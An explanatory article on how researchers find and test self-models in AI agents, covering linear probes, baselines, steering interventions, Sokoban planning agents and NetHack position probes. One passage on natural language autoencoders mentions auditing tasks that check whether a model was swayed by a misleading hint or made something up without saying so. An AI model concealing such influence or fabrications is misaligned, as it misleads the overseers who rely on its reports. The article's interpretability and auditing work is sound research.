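# Inspecting an AI agent's model of itself

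## What is a self-model, and which agents have one?

A self-model is the part of an agent's internal state or learned model that represents the agent itself and is used to predict or control what it does. A robot arm reaching for a cup needs to estimate how long its forearm is and where its hand will end up when a motor turns. A program that plays a video game from the screen has to find out which of the moving figures it controls. Agents can pick up this information as a by-product of learning to act, without anyone programming it in. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and language-model interpretability have looked for it in the activity of neural networks.

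### Agents, policies and world models

An agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule that picks those actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's task and history (everything it has observed and done so far) to a probability distribution over actions. In most current systems, a neural network implements this mapping. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that scores how well it is doing.

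A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment changes, usually given the agent's actions. It can be written as a distribution p(next state | state, action). Researchers use the term loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which can run forward on their own to produce imagined futures, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is spread through a large network and has no separate part that can be run.

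The "state" in the formula is rarely the true state of the world, which the agent usually cannot see. A network compresses the history into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and the world model predicts how that vector will change. Training determines what information the vector keeps. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a latent state can be good enough for predicting future observations but lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions, or be good enough for choosing actions but not for predicting observations. Zhu gives the extreme example of an encoder that always returns the same vector, which makes the next vector perfectly predictable but the encoder useless. So a fact about the agent may be missing from its latent state simply because training never required it.

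A model-based agent uses a world model to choose its actions or train its policy. A model-free agent learns its policy, or its estimates of future reward, directly from experience. These labels describe how the agent was built and are a poor guide to what its network ends up containing. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent with enough general competence has learned a world model, however it was trained. Their agent receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, and it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. In the proof, the agent is given either-or goals, and its choice between the two options reveals which it is more likely to achieve. Many such choices are enough to calculate the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition of true probability P, the error is at most √(2P(1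 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5 and n = 51, this bound is 0.1 for the best possible agent and about 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often. The result fails for agents that care only about the next step, and nothing useful about the environment follows from their choices.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. If the state includes the agent's body, the recovered model covers the body too, which is a reason to expect at least a partial self-model in capable model-free agents. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the proof shows that the agent's behaviour determines the model, but not where in the network the information sits or that a probe (a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the network's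 internal activity) would find it there.

### Four things a self-model may contain

Roboticists tend to use the term "self-model" narrowly. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a robot self-model as a general-purpose representation of the robot's physical shape and structure. Other fields include more in a self-model, and an agent may well have some of its parts but not others.

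The simplest things a self-model can represent are the body and its position. This may include the arrangement of the limbs and the angles of the joints or, for a character in a game, just its square on the map. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues, 2020) describes the human body schema as a sensorimotor representation of the body's structure and position. It draws on vision, touch and proprioception, the sense of the state of one's own body, which lets a person touch their nose with their eyes shut. In a robot, sensors that measure joint angles provide proprioception.

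An agent may also represent the effects of its own actions, such as what a motor command does to its arm and what the arm then does to a cup. No sharp line divides this content from the world model. A prediction that the hand will move ten centimetres to the left is about the agent, but a prediction that the cup will then fall is about both the world and what the agent can cause in it.

Predicting what an action would do is different from predicting whether one will take it. An agent's future choices belong in the same category as its knowledge and traits. Which move a game-playing agent would pick five turns from now is a future choice, whether a language model will be able to answer a question depends on its knowledge, and whether it leans towards risky options is a trait. *AI models as consciousness attributors*, summarising earlier experiments, reports that language models can learn limited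 facts about their own behavioural dispositions but fail on more complex or unfamiliar tests of self-knowledge.

A self-model also marks which inputs are the agent's own. Speakers hear their own voices along with everyone else's, and the brain tells them apart with the help of an efference copy, an internal copy of a motor command that it uses to predict the sensory effects of its own action. Unlike proprioception, which senses where the arm is, an efference copy carries the command sent to the arm. Neuroscientists often prefer the wider term "corollary discharge", because the signal need not be a literal copy of the command. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers record people's brain activity while they repeat a syllable such as "ah" and later while they listen to a recording of the same sounds. The auditory cortex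 responds less while they talk than while they listen. If the researchers distort the voice as the person speaks, the response is larger again, so the signal seems to carry a fairly exact prediction of how the voice should sound. Many models of the circuit contain a comparator that checks this prediction against the incoming sound and tags the sound as self-made if they match.

Inspecting an agent's self-model doesn't require deciding whether the agent is conscious, although part of the literature connects the two. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that some theories make representations of one's own mental states a requirement for consciousness, and Thomas Metzinger based a theory of conscious experience on the self-model. In *Probing for consciousness in machines* (2025), Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues trained probes to read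 a game-playing agent's position from its network and presented the result as a step towards machine consciousness. One can accept their measurements without accepting that interpretation, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) roughly does. It takes the experiment to show structural precursors, but neither consciousness nor a full self-model. In robotics, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos set felt experience aside in *Building a robotic self* (2026) and ask what mechanisms would let a robot answer the questions "is this my body?" and "did I do it?"

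### Where a self-model can sit

**Dreamer** is a family of model-based agents from Danijar Hafner and co-workers. The version in Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has three networks: a world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic, which estimates future reward. At each step the world model computes a new memory from the previous memory, encoded observation and action. It predicts the next encoded observation from this memory alone, then encodes the real one. The memory and encoding together form the latent state, from which the model reconstructs the image and predicts the reward. The actor learns from imagined futures, in which it chooses the actions and the world model predicts the consequences.

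The action is thus an input to the world model. To predict well, the model has to represent what the agent's actions do, and it has to represent the agent's body when the body appears in the observations. For example, given five images of a simulated four-legged robot and the full list of its actions, the model predicted the next 45 frames. But the model does not need to represent how the agent chooses its actions. Zhu writes the joint probability of the next action and the next observation as the product of the policy and the action-conditioned dynamics, and Dreamer's world model learns only the dynamics. The actor represents how the agent chooses, and so, indirectly, does the critic, because its estimates assume that the actor will keep behaving as it does now.

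In the standard design, the world model receives its own agent's action but not the actions of any other agents in the environment, so it has to predict those from context. It could therefore end up with a better model of how other agents choose than of how its own actor does.

The action fed into the world model serves as an efference copy, which the agent could use to mark inputs as its own. Training penalises the gap between the predicted and actual encodings, similar to the gap a comparator would measure. But nothing in the design turns that gap into a label marking an input as the agent's own, so the network must have learned any such label it has.

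Later versions combine the policy and world model in one network but still restrict what information passes between them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The positions that carry the task and produce the policy can take input from all the others, but the others cannot take input from them. The designers wanted the predicted future to depend directly on actions alone. If the world model had had access to the task, it could have predicted the outcome from what the agent was trying to do.

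*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent whose model predicts the agent's own choices. MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function then takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. At every imagined state, a prediction function outputs a policy and a value (the reward still to come). Training pushes the policy towards the moves that MuZero's own search settled on when play reached the corresponding point. The network therefore learns to predict what the full agent, including its search, would do several steps ahead.

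This output meets the definition of a self-model because it represents the agent's choices and the agent uses it to act. Whether to call it one is still partly a matter of taste, since it also steers the search and so helps produce the behaviour it predicts. Training doesn't require the hidden state to match the environment or to allow reconstruction of the image, so it may represent the position of the agent's body, such as a game character, only as far as that position bears on rewards, values and moves.

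An agent's behavior also affects where its model is accurate. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple control tasks and games, and used the learned models to estimate the value of various policies. The estimates got worse the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the training data, so MuZero's model is most reliable about futures that MuZero itself would bring about.

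**Language models.** A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Zhu shows that when an agent's task, observations and actions are written as one sequence, a single network can learn both a policy and a world model this way. Learning to predict the action tokens amounts to learning a policy, and learning to predict the observation tokens that follow amounts to learning a world model. The same network also predicts text written by people, which makes up nearly all of its early training data. When it runs, its own output comes back to it as input in the same form as text from anyone else.

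So a language model's design sets aside no place for a self-model. The model has no body, and its knowledge of what actions do, such as what a web page will show after a click, is stored in the same weights as its general knowledge about web pages. Its dispositions are stored in the weights that also imitate other writers. To distinguish its own text from a user's, it must rely on cues in the text, such as turn markers. A language model is also not a model-based agent in the strict sense unless someone arranges for its predictions to guide its choice of actions. Some web agents that Zhu describes do this by using a language model to simulate the sites they visit.

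**Robots with a separate module.** Engineers build the self-model into these robots on purpose, so an inspector knows where to look. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), one fixed camera films a humanoid alongside people and other robots. One module takes the robot's 29 joint angles and the direction it faces, and picks out the body in the image whose shape fits them. Another module learns from that body's outline to predict which points in space the robot fills in any pose. The robot can use these predictions to reach for targets and plan movements that avoid collisions. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), two earlier self-modelling systems assumed that the robot already knew which body in the camera view was its own.

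Robots can also adapt to damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with control adaptation, in which a damaged robot searches for a policy that works and never models its own configuration. Recovering from a broken leg therefore does not show that a robot has a self-model. Similarly, model-free agents like the one Immertreu and colleagues examined are designed without a world model, so any self-model they have is a by-product of training, and we can only find out whether they have one by inspecting them.

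### What an audit asks

An audit has to establish separately what an agent's self-model contains, whether that content is accurate, and whether the agent's behaviour depends on it.

Researchers use probes to test what a self-model contains. When a probe predicts an agent's position from its internal activity with better than chance accuracy, Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the activity holds information about position "or something correlated to it". The qualification matters because the activity may hold only a correlate.

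A self-model's accuracy has to be checked against something outside the model, and the most convenient check may be the wrong one. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a self-model can fit camera images of a robot well while getting the geometry of the robot's joints wrong. They therefore also checked their model against measured positions of a real arm's tip. Its median error was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. A body model that was accurate in the factory can also become inaccurate when a joint wears or a leg bends.

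Dependence is the hardest to establish, because an agent can have a good model and make little use of it. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari games to a single simulation, so that it chose moves from its policy output with no lookahead, and it still played well. If someone had found an accurate model of action effects inside that agent and concluded that it chose its moves by consulting the model, they would have been mostly wrong about those games. Testing for dependence requires changing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

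## How does a probe read an agent's internal state, and what does a good score prove?

A good probe score shows that an agent's internal activity carries information about whatever the probe predicts, but not where that information came from or whether the agent uses it.

### Training a linear probe

Researchers first fix the agent's weights and run it for many episodes (complete games or tasks). At each step they record the activity of one layer as a vector h of d numbers, along with a label y for whatever they hope to find. The label may concern the present, such as the square the agent stands on, or the future, such as the direction it will take at the next junction. They fill in labels about the future after the episode ends, by looking up what the agent did.

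The simplest probe is linear. It has a matrix W, with one row of weights for each possible label, and a vector b, with one offset for each. Label k gets the score s_k = w_k · h + b_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y = k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the true labels. Each row w_k is then a direction in the space of possible activity, and label k becomes more probable the further h lies along it. For a continuous quantity such as a joint angle, linear regression replaces the softmax, and the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe explains. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) applies this method to a model-based agent, fitting the regressions on 25,000 encodings of what the agent sees and scoring them on 5,000 others.

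The test should use whole episodes left out of training. Two consecutive steps of a game look almost the same, so if one were in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could score well just by matching them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, where they probed language-model agents working on long tasks. Their 72,912 decision points came from only 600 questions, so they kept all the points from each question together in either the training set or the test set.

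### Information that was already in the input

Anything visible in the observation can carry over into the network's activity, even if the network does nothing with it. If a game shows the player's character on screen, a probe on an early layer may well locate the character, whether or not the agent represents that character as itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input and comparing the two scores.

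Wang and colleagues used probes on the hidden state just before each action to predict whether the agent needed to compress its history or recall something that had dropped out of it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The hidden state gave 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. Observable facts, such as context length and the number of turns so far, gave 0.758 and 0.549. The recall result is better evidence of an internal signal, because observable facts account for most of the compression score but predict recall only slightly better than guessing.

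A probe on the raw input is easy to beat, however, because even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in ways that make new things readable to a linear probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, advised taking this into account when judging a trained network's score. Another comparison is a network whose training gave it no reason to learn the feature. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a transformer on games of Othello in which each simulated player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on random play, because discs pile up in the favoured corner and both networks track the discs. Only the six-point difference suggests that the first network represented the player.

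Probes for future behaviour also have to beat a baseline that guesses from frequency alone. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted which token (a word or word-piece) a language model would write a given number of positions later. On general text, at eight positions ahead, they scored no better than a baseline that used only how common each token is. For an agent that mostly walks left, the equivalent baseline is to guess "left" every time.

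### Probes that do the computing themselves

A large enough probe can learn to compute the label from any activity that preserves the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this risk, using probes that read parts of speech from a language model. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network was not trained on these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

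A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored slightly higher on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it could learn nearly anything. It scored 92.8% on the random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly affected its score on the real tags.

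*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because their ideal solution is a lookup table, which is an odd thing to measure a probe against. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control scores fall sharply when the probes read a network with random weights, so the scores depend on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is still a reasonable way to choose between probes, but it does not isolate what the probe contributes.

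The control also has to match the shortcut available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut is a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at a position. The probes scored higher than the second control in all 50 cases, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. For an agent in a maze, the shortcut would be the square it occupies. Shuffling the labels among visits to the same square would show how well a probe can do from location alone.

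### From reading to writing

Language models, like MuZero in Atari games, can hold information that they make little use of. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models, with 7, 20 and 32 billion parameters, navigate a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. They used a linear probe on the hidden state to predict the best move given the part of the map the model had seen. In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In fewer than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe missed it. The probe also did well when a wall forced a detour and straight-line distance was misleading, which is evidence against a simple geometric shortcut. But the hidden state also holds the map, so the probe could still be computing part of the ranking of moves itself.

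One test for dependence replaces h with h + αw_k, which pushes the activity along the direction for label k with strength α. Luo and colleagues tried a version of this, and it had little consistent effect on the models' choices. They then learned a different direction from how hidden states change when the values of the available actions change. Pushing along that direction shifted the choices more reliably, especially in later layers. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the models didn't use value information. The best direction for reading a quantity may not be the one that affects the rest of the network.

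The common way to delete information from h is to take the probe's direction as a unit vector ŵ and subtract the part of h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h · ŵ)ŵ. The information can survive this. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, applied the method to small sequence-processing networks and then trained a fresh probe on what was left, which recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first number. Deletion leaves (0, y), and a fresh probe can recover y from the second number. The network's performance after deletion doesn't settle whether it needs y. If the rest of the network uses the first number, performance collapses even though y is still present. If it uses the second, performance holds up even though the network relies on y completely.

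Jiang's solution is to keep training probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 for random deletions, so most of their performance depended on information that had seemed unused. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a copy stored in a nonlinear form would remain.

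### A puzzle-playing agent that plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined small probes, a raw-input baseline and interventions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

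The agent is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. It trained for 250 million steps. Its network has three recurrent layers, and each layer has a memory, called the cell state, that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layers update three times before each move, and each update is called a "tick".

Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent had a plan, it would represent the plan as labels on the board's squares. They gave every square two labels. The first records whether the agent will step onto that square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The second records whether the agent will push a box off that square again and, if so, in which direction it will next push it. Each label has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The labels cover what the previous section called the agent's future choices and the effects of its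 actions.

The smaller probe reads only the 32 numbers at the square in question and has 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. The larger one reads a three-by-three patch and has 1,440. Bush and colleagues trained both on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. They scored the probes with macro F1 because "never" is the right answer for most squares, which makes plain accuracy nearly useless. F1 combines how often the probe is right when it gives a label with how many true cases of that label it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five labels. The average matters because a probe can do well on "never" while missing most of the directions. For the agent's moves, a probe on the raw observation of a single square scored 0.90 on "never" and zero on three of the four directions.

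The table gives the results for the 160-parameter probes, with macro F1 calculated from the per-label scores Bush and colleagues report. The steering columns show the results of the intervention described below, with figures for random vectors of similar length in brackets.

| Activity read or changed | Own moves: macro F1 | Own moves: steering success | Box pushes: macro F1 | Box pushes: steering success |
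|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 0.87 | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 0.93 | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 0.87 | 80.6% (4.1%) |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | – | 0.25 | – |

With the three-by-three patch, the raw-observation scores doubled to 0.46 and 0.52, while the cell-state scores rose only to between 0.88 and 0.95. This suggests that the cell state holds information about a square mostly at that square. The baseline is weak, because a linear probe on a few raw squares cannot follow a corridor. The stronger evidence is that the smaller probe reads too little of the board to trace a route across it, so the network must have traced the route.

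Bush and colleagues also tried using the agent's action one to ten steps ahead as the label. Probes with 10,240 parameters, trained on a layer's entire cell state, only slightly outperformed their baseline at predicting it. The agent seems to store its plan as routes on a map rather than as an ordered list of moves. A researcher who had tested only for the list might have reported that the agent had no plan. *FlexiWorld* (2026) similarly cautions that its own probes of a world model measure what a linear regression can recover from the features, not how good the features are for every purpose.

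**How the plans form.** Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes at every tick. Over time, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour more closely. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the early plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box, but within a few ticks the plan switched to a longer route. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the plan changed to go round it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes did not change.

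The network formed box routes even on boards from which the experimenters had removed the agent. It therefore does not need to locate the agent's body to plan these routes, which look more like a solution to the puzzle than the agent's forecast of its own behavior. Sokoban also has only one mover, so a different kind of test is needed to distinguish a model of the agent's own moves from a model of how anyone would move.

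To try to write a plan into the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. At each step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

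As the table shows, this worked at least nine times in ten for the agent's own path, and between 56% and 81% of the time for boxes. Random vectors did far worse on average, although their results varied widely. The plan that the probes decoded usually switched to the long route as well. The agent never solved a further set of levels without extra time to think, but writing the right direction into its internal state let it solve some of them immediately. The probes read box pushes more accurately than the agent's own moves at every layer, yet box pushes were harder to change, which is another reason not to treat a probe's score as a measure of influence.

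Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) got a different ranking from the same type of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They used ordinary hard levels and edited only the square where the agent or box currently was. Their probe for the agent's direction had an F1 of 72.3 out of 100, but using it to redirect the agent worked only 7.1% of the time. For box directions, the figures were 86.4 and 49.3%. The levels explain some of the difference between the two studies. In a hard puzzle, most alternative moves are mistakes, and the network tends to repair its plan after a bad edit, whereas the levels used by Bush and colleagues always had a second route that worked.

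The probe was also a poor tool for steering the agent. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state by eye instead of using a probe. Each channel holds one number per square, and many are active along the squares where the agent or a box will move in a given direction. Editing the agent-movement channels redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe under the most generous scoring. The 53.2% figure understates the channels' role, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

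The weights between these channels encode how each move changes position, so a model-free agent had learned part of a world model, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest for a competent agent. Whether it plans in the full sense depends on whether it evaluates its options. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, judge them by their predicted consequences and act on them. They have quantitative evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but their evidence that it judges them consists of examples in which a bad plan gives way to a better one. The 2024 study looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The 2025 study found a mechanism that could produce such changes without a stored value. Obstacles create negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, leaving room for another.

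### Tools that need no label

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. Several newer tools try to describe a network's activity without that first guess.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activity vector from just a few of them. Someone still has to work out what each direction stands for, and there are growing doubts about how much the directions reveal. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes built on autoencoders with ordinary probes across many datasets, in conditions meant to favour the autoencoders, and finds no real advantage over good ordinary probes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with part of their weights frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe could use five directions. A plain linear probe is therefore the better starting point for a researcher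 who already has a label. An autoencoder is more useful for suggesting labels that nobody had considered.

Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes in another model's activity and answers questions about it in plain language. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples, and training one for a model of 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on a single high-end chip. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the answers are often vague or invented, and that an oracle may simply recover the text the model was reading and answer from that. The second weakness is the raw-input problem again, in a form that is harder to control for. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers come with no measure of certainty, whereas a probe at least gives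 a probability.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, also need no question. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activity vector h into a description z, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR is the reconstructor. This formula rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor recover the vector, but doesn't require them to be true.

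*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the descriptions picked out the right activity in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activity. When the alternative was a fluent account of the same activity with one, two or four claims made false, the true account won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Longer training does not fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, as training continues under the standard method, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also pick up more unsupported details. It proposes a different training signal that slows the growth of those details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested the tool on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a misleading hint had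 swayed a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Scores on every task rose early in training, but some later fell.

These describers are built from language models and read language models, so they can't be used on a Sokoban player or a robot arm. In a language model, they can suggest what to probe for. If a describer produces a description of the model expecting to fail its task, a researcher can label episodes by whether the model failed, train a probe on half of them, test it on the rest, and then change the model's internal activity to see whether the model gives up sooner.

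## What have probes found in agents trained alone?

In agents trained alone, probes can often read the position of the agent's body and, less accurately, its speed. There is much less evidence that these agents represent the fact that they are acting, and some of it comes from a network that its designer trained to carry that information.

### An agent's position in a NetHack room

Immertreu and colleagues trained their agents in 15-by-15-square rooms from NetHack, a dungeon game played on a grid of symbols. The agent started on a random square and had to find a staircase. It earned 1 point for reaching the staircase and lost 0.001 points for each step. One type of room was empty, one had three monsters, and one had 15 hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square. The last type had both monsters and traps and was dark, so the agent could see only the squares next to its own.

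The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard model-free method. For each trained agent, the researchers recorded 230,000 moments of play, trained probes on 200,000 of them and tested the probes on the rest. They do not mention keeping all moments from an episode in the same set, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. The probes predicted the agent's column and row separately, so a score of 50% means that half of these predictions were right, which is easier than predicting the exact square half the time.

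In the first experiment, the agent had no memory and received the whole map along with a nine-by-nine close-up centred on itself. The best probe scored 35.1% in the dark room, where a random guess among 15 columns or rows would score 6.7%. This is weak evidence that the agent models itself, because the map already shows the agent's symbol on the right square, and any layer that passes the map along will also carry the position. Consistent with that explanation, scores were highest in the early layers that process the map and fell to 25.2% in the last layer before the action. In the lit room with traps, no probe scored above 8.8%, although the map showed the position just as plainly, so probes can evidently miss information that is there.

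In their second experiment, Immertreu and colleagues removed the map and showed the agent only the five-by-five squares around it. They also added an LSTM, a recurrent network whose cell state held 512 numbers. They excluded every moment when the agent was within two squares of a wall, so no wall was in view and the current observation alone was not enough to determine the agent's position. This left 11 possible columns and 11 possible rows, for a chance score of 9.1%. A third experiment cut the view to three by three squares and excluded only the squares next to the walls, which put chance at 7.7%.

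The best scores in both experiments came from nonlinear probes on the cell state:

| Room | 5×5 view (chance 9.1%) | 3×3 view (chance 7.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Monsters and traps, dark | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Linear probes on the same memory scored between two and eight points lower. If row and column errors were independent, a probe scoring 67.4% would find the exact square about 45% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a guess. The agent presumably made this possible by keeping track of how far it had moved since it last saw a wall.

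Teleportation should disrupt that kind of tracking, and with the smaller view, scores were lower in the room with traps than in the empty one. With the larger view they were higher, and nobody has explained why. Each score is based on ten repetitions that retrained the probe but not the agent, so the small spread between them (less than one point) doesn't measure how much the results would differ with a second agent.

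Chance is also an easy baseline to beat here, since an agent heading for a staircase doesn't visit all squares equally often. If it searches every room in the same order, a probe could predict its position from how far the search has progressed. The score of 67.4% is probably too high for such shortcuts to explain, but 30.4% is much weaker evidence.

Immertreu and colleagues concede that position alone does not separate a self-model from a world model. "I am five squares from the left wall" and "the left wall is five squares to my left" state the same fact, so either a good map of the room or a representation of the agent would contain it. They started from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory, which bases the self-model on stable sensations from inside the body and the world model on changing observations of the outside. By that standard their probes read a world model, since the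 agent had to work out its position from what it saw of the room. They suggest giving future agents internal quantities to track, such as health points, and tying rewards to them.

They also made no intervention. For later work, they propose altering the activity that carries position and checking whether the agent's route changes sensibly. A similar test succeeded for planned routes in Bush and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, but for position in these rooms we know only that the information was in memory.

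### Using an action without representing it

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) tested whether a network's state shows that the network is acting. The system is tiny, with a recurrent network of 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters in total. Its world usually consists of four wave-like signals with a little random noise, and its task is to predict the next value of every signal. When the network acts, it adds twice its action to the first signal and doesn't affect the other three.

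Ye measures how much it helps to know the action with a quantity called agency gain:

A = ‖o − ô_world‖² − ‖o − ô_self‖²

Here o is the next observation, ô_self is the prediction of a model that receives the action, and ô_world is the prediction of an otherwise identical model that does not. Suppose the action is +1 or −1 with equal probability and has an effect size of 2, so it shifts the signal by +2 or −2. A model that does not receive the action does best by predicting no shift, so its squared error is 2² = 4 every time. A model that receives the action predicts the shift exactly and has no error. The agency gain is 4 − 0 = 4. Noise in the signal adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels out.

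If the action were always +1, it would move the signal just as far, but the agency gain would be zero because the model without the action would learn to add 2. When Ye tried to train the network to increase its agency gain, the network settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared. A different rule worked better. At each step, the system compared four candidate actions and took the one on which the two models disagreed most. Knowing the action then removed an average of 84% of the prediction error over five runs.

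The gain also shrinks if the network's state already predicts the action, because both of Ye's models have access to that state. Suppose the state predicts the action's sign correctly nine times out of ten. When +1 is more likely, the best guess for the shift is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The squared error is then 0.4² = 0.16 in nine cases out of ten and 3.6² = 12.96 in the tenth, for an average of 1.44. The agency gain falls from 4 to 1.44 even though the action has the same effect as before. An agent that represents its own upcoming actions well therefore gets a lower score, which makes agency gain a poor measure of how much of a self-model an agent has.

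Ye tested whether the predictions relied on the action by replacing the action input with zero while leaving the actual action in place. This increased the error about 17-fold. But the same test increased the error about 140-fold in one of the networks with a locked action, although knowing the action gave that network almost no advantage. Its model had adapted to a large constant input and failed when that input became zero. An intervention can therefore have a large effect even when the input it changes carries little useful information.

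To test whether the network represented its own activity, Ye made it alternate between bursts of action and quiet periods. A linear probe on the network's state was only 70% accurate at detecting whether the network was acting, and Ye attributes even this to traces of the action in the current input.

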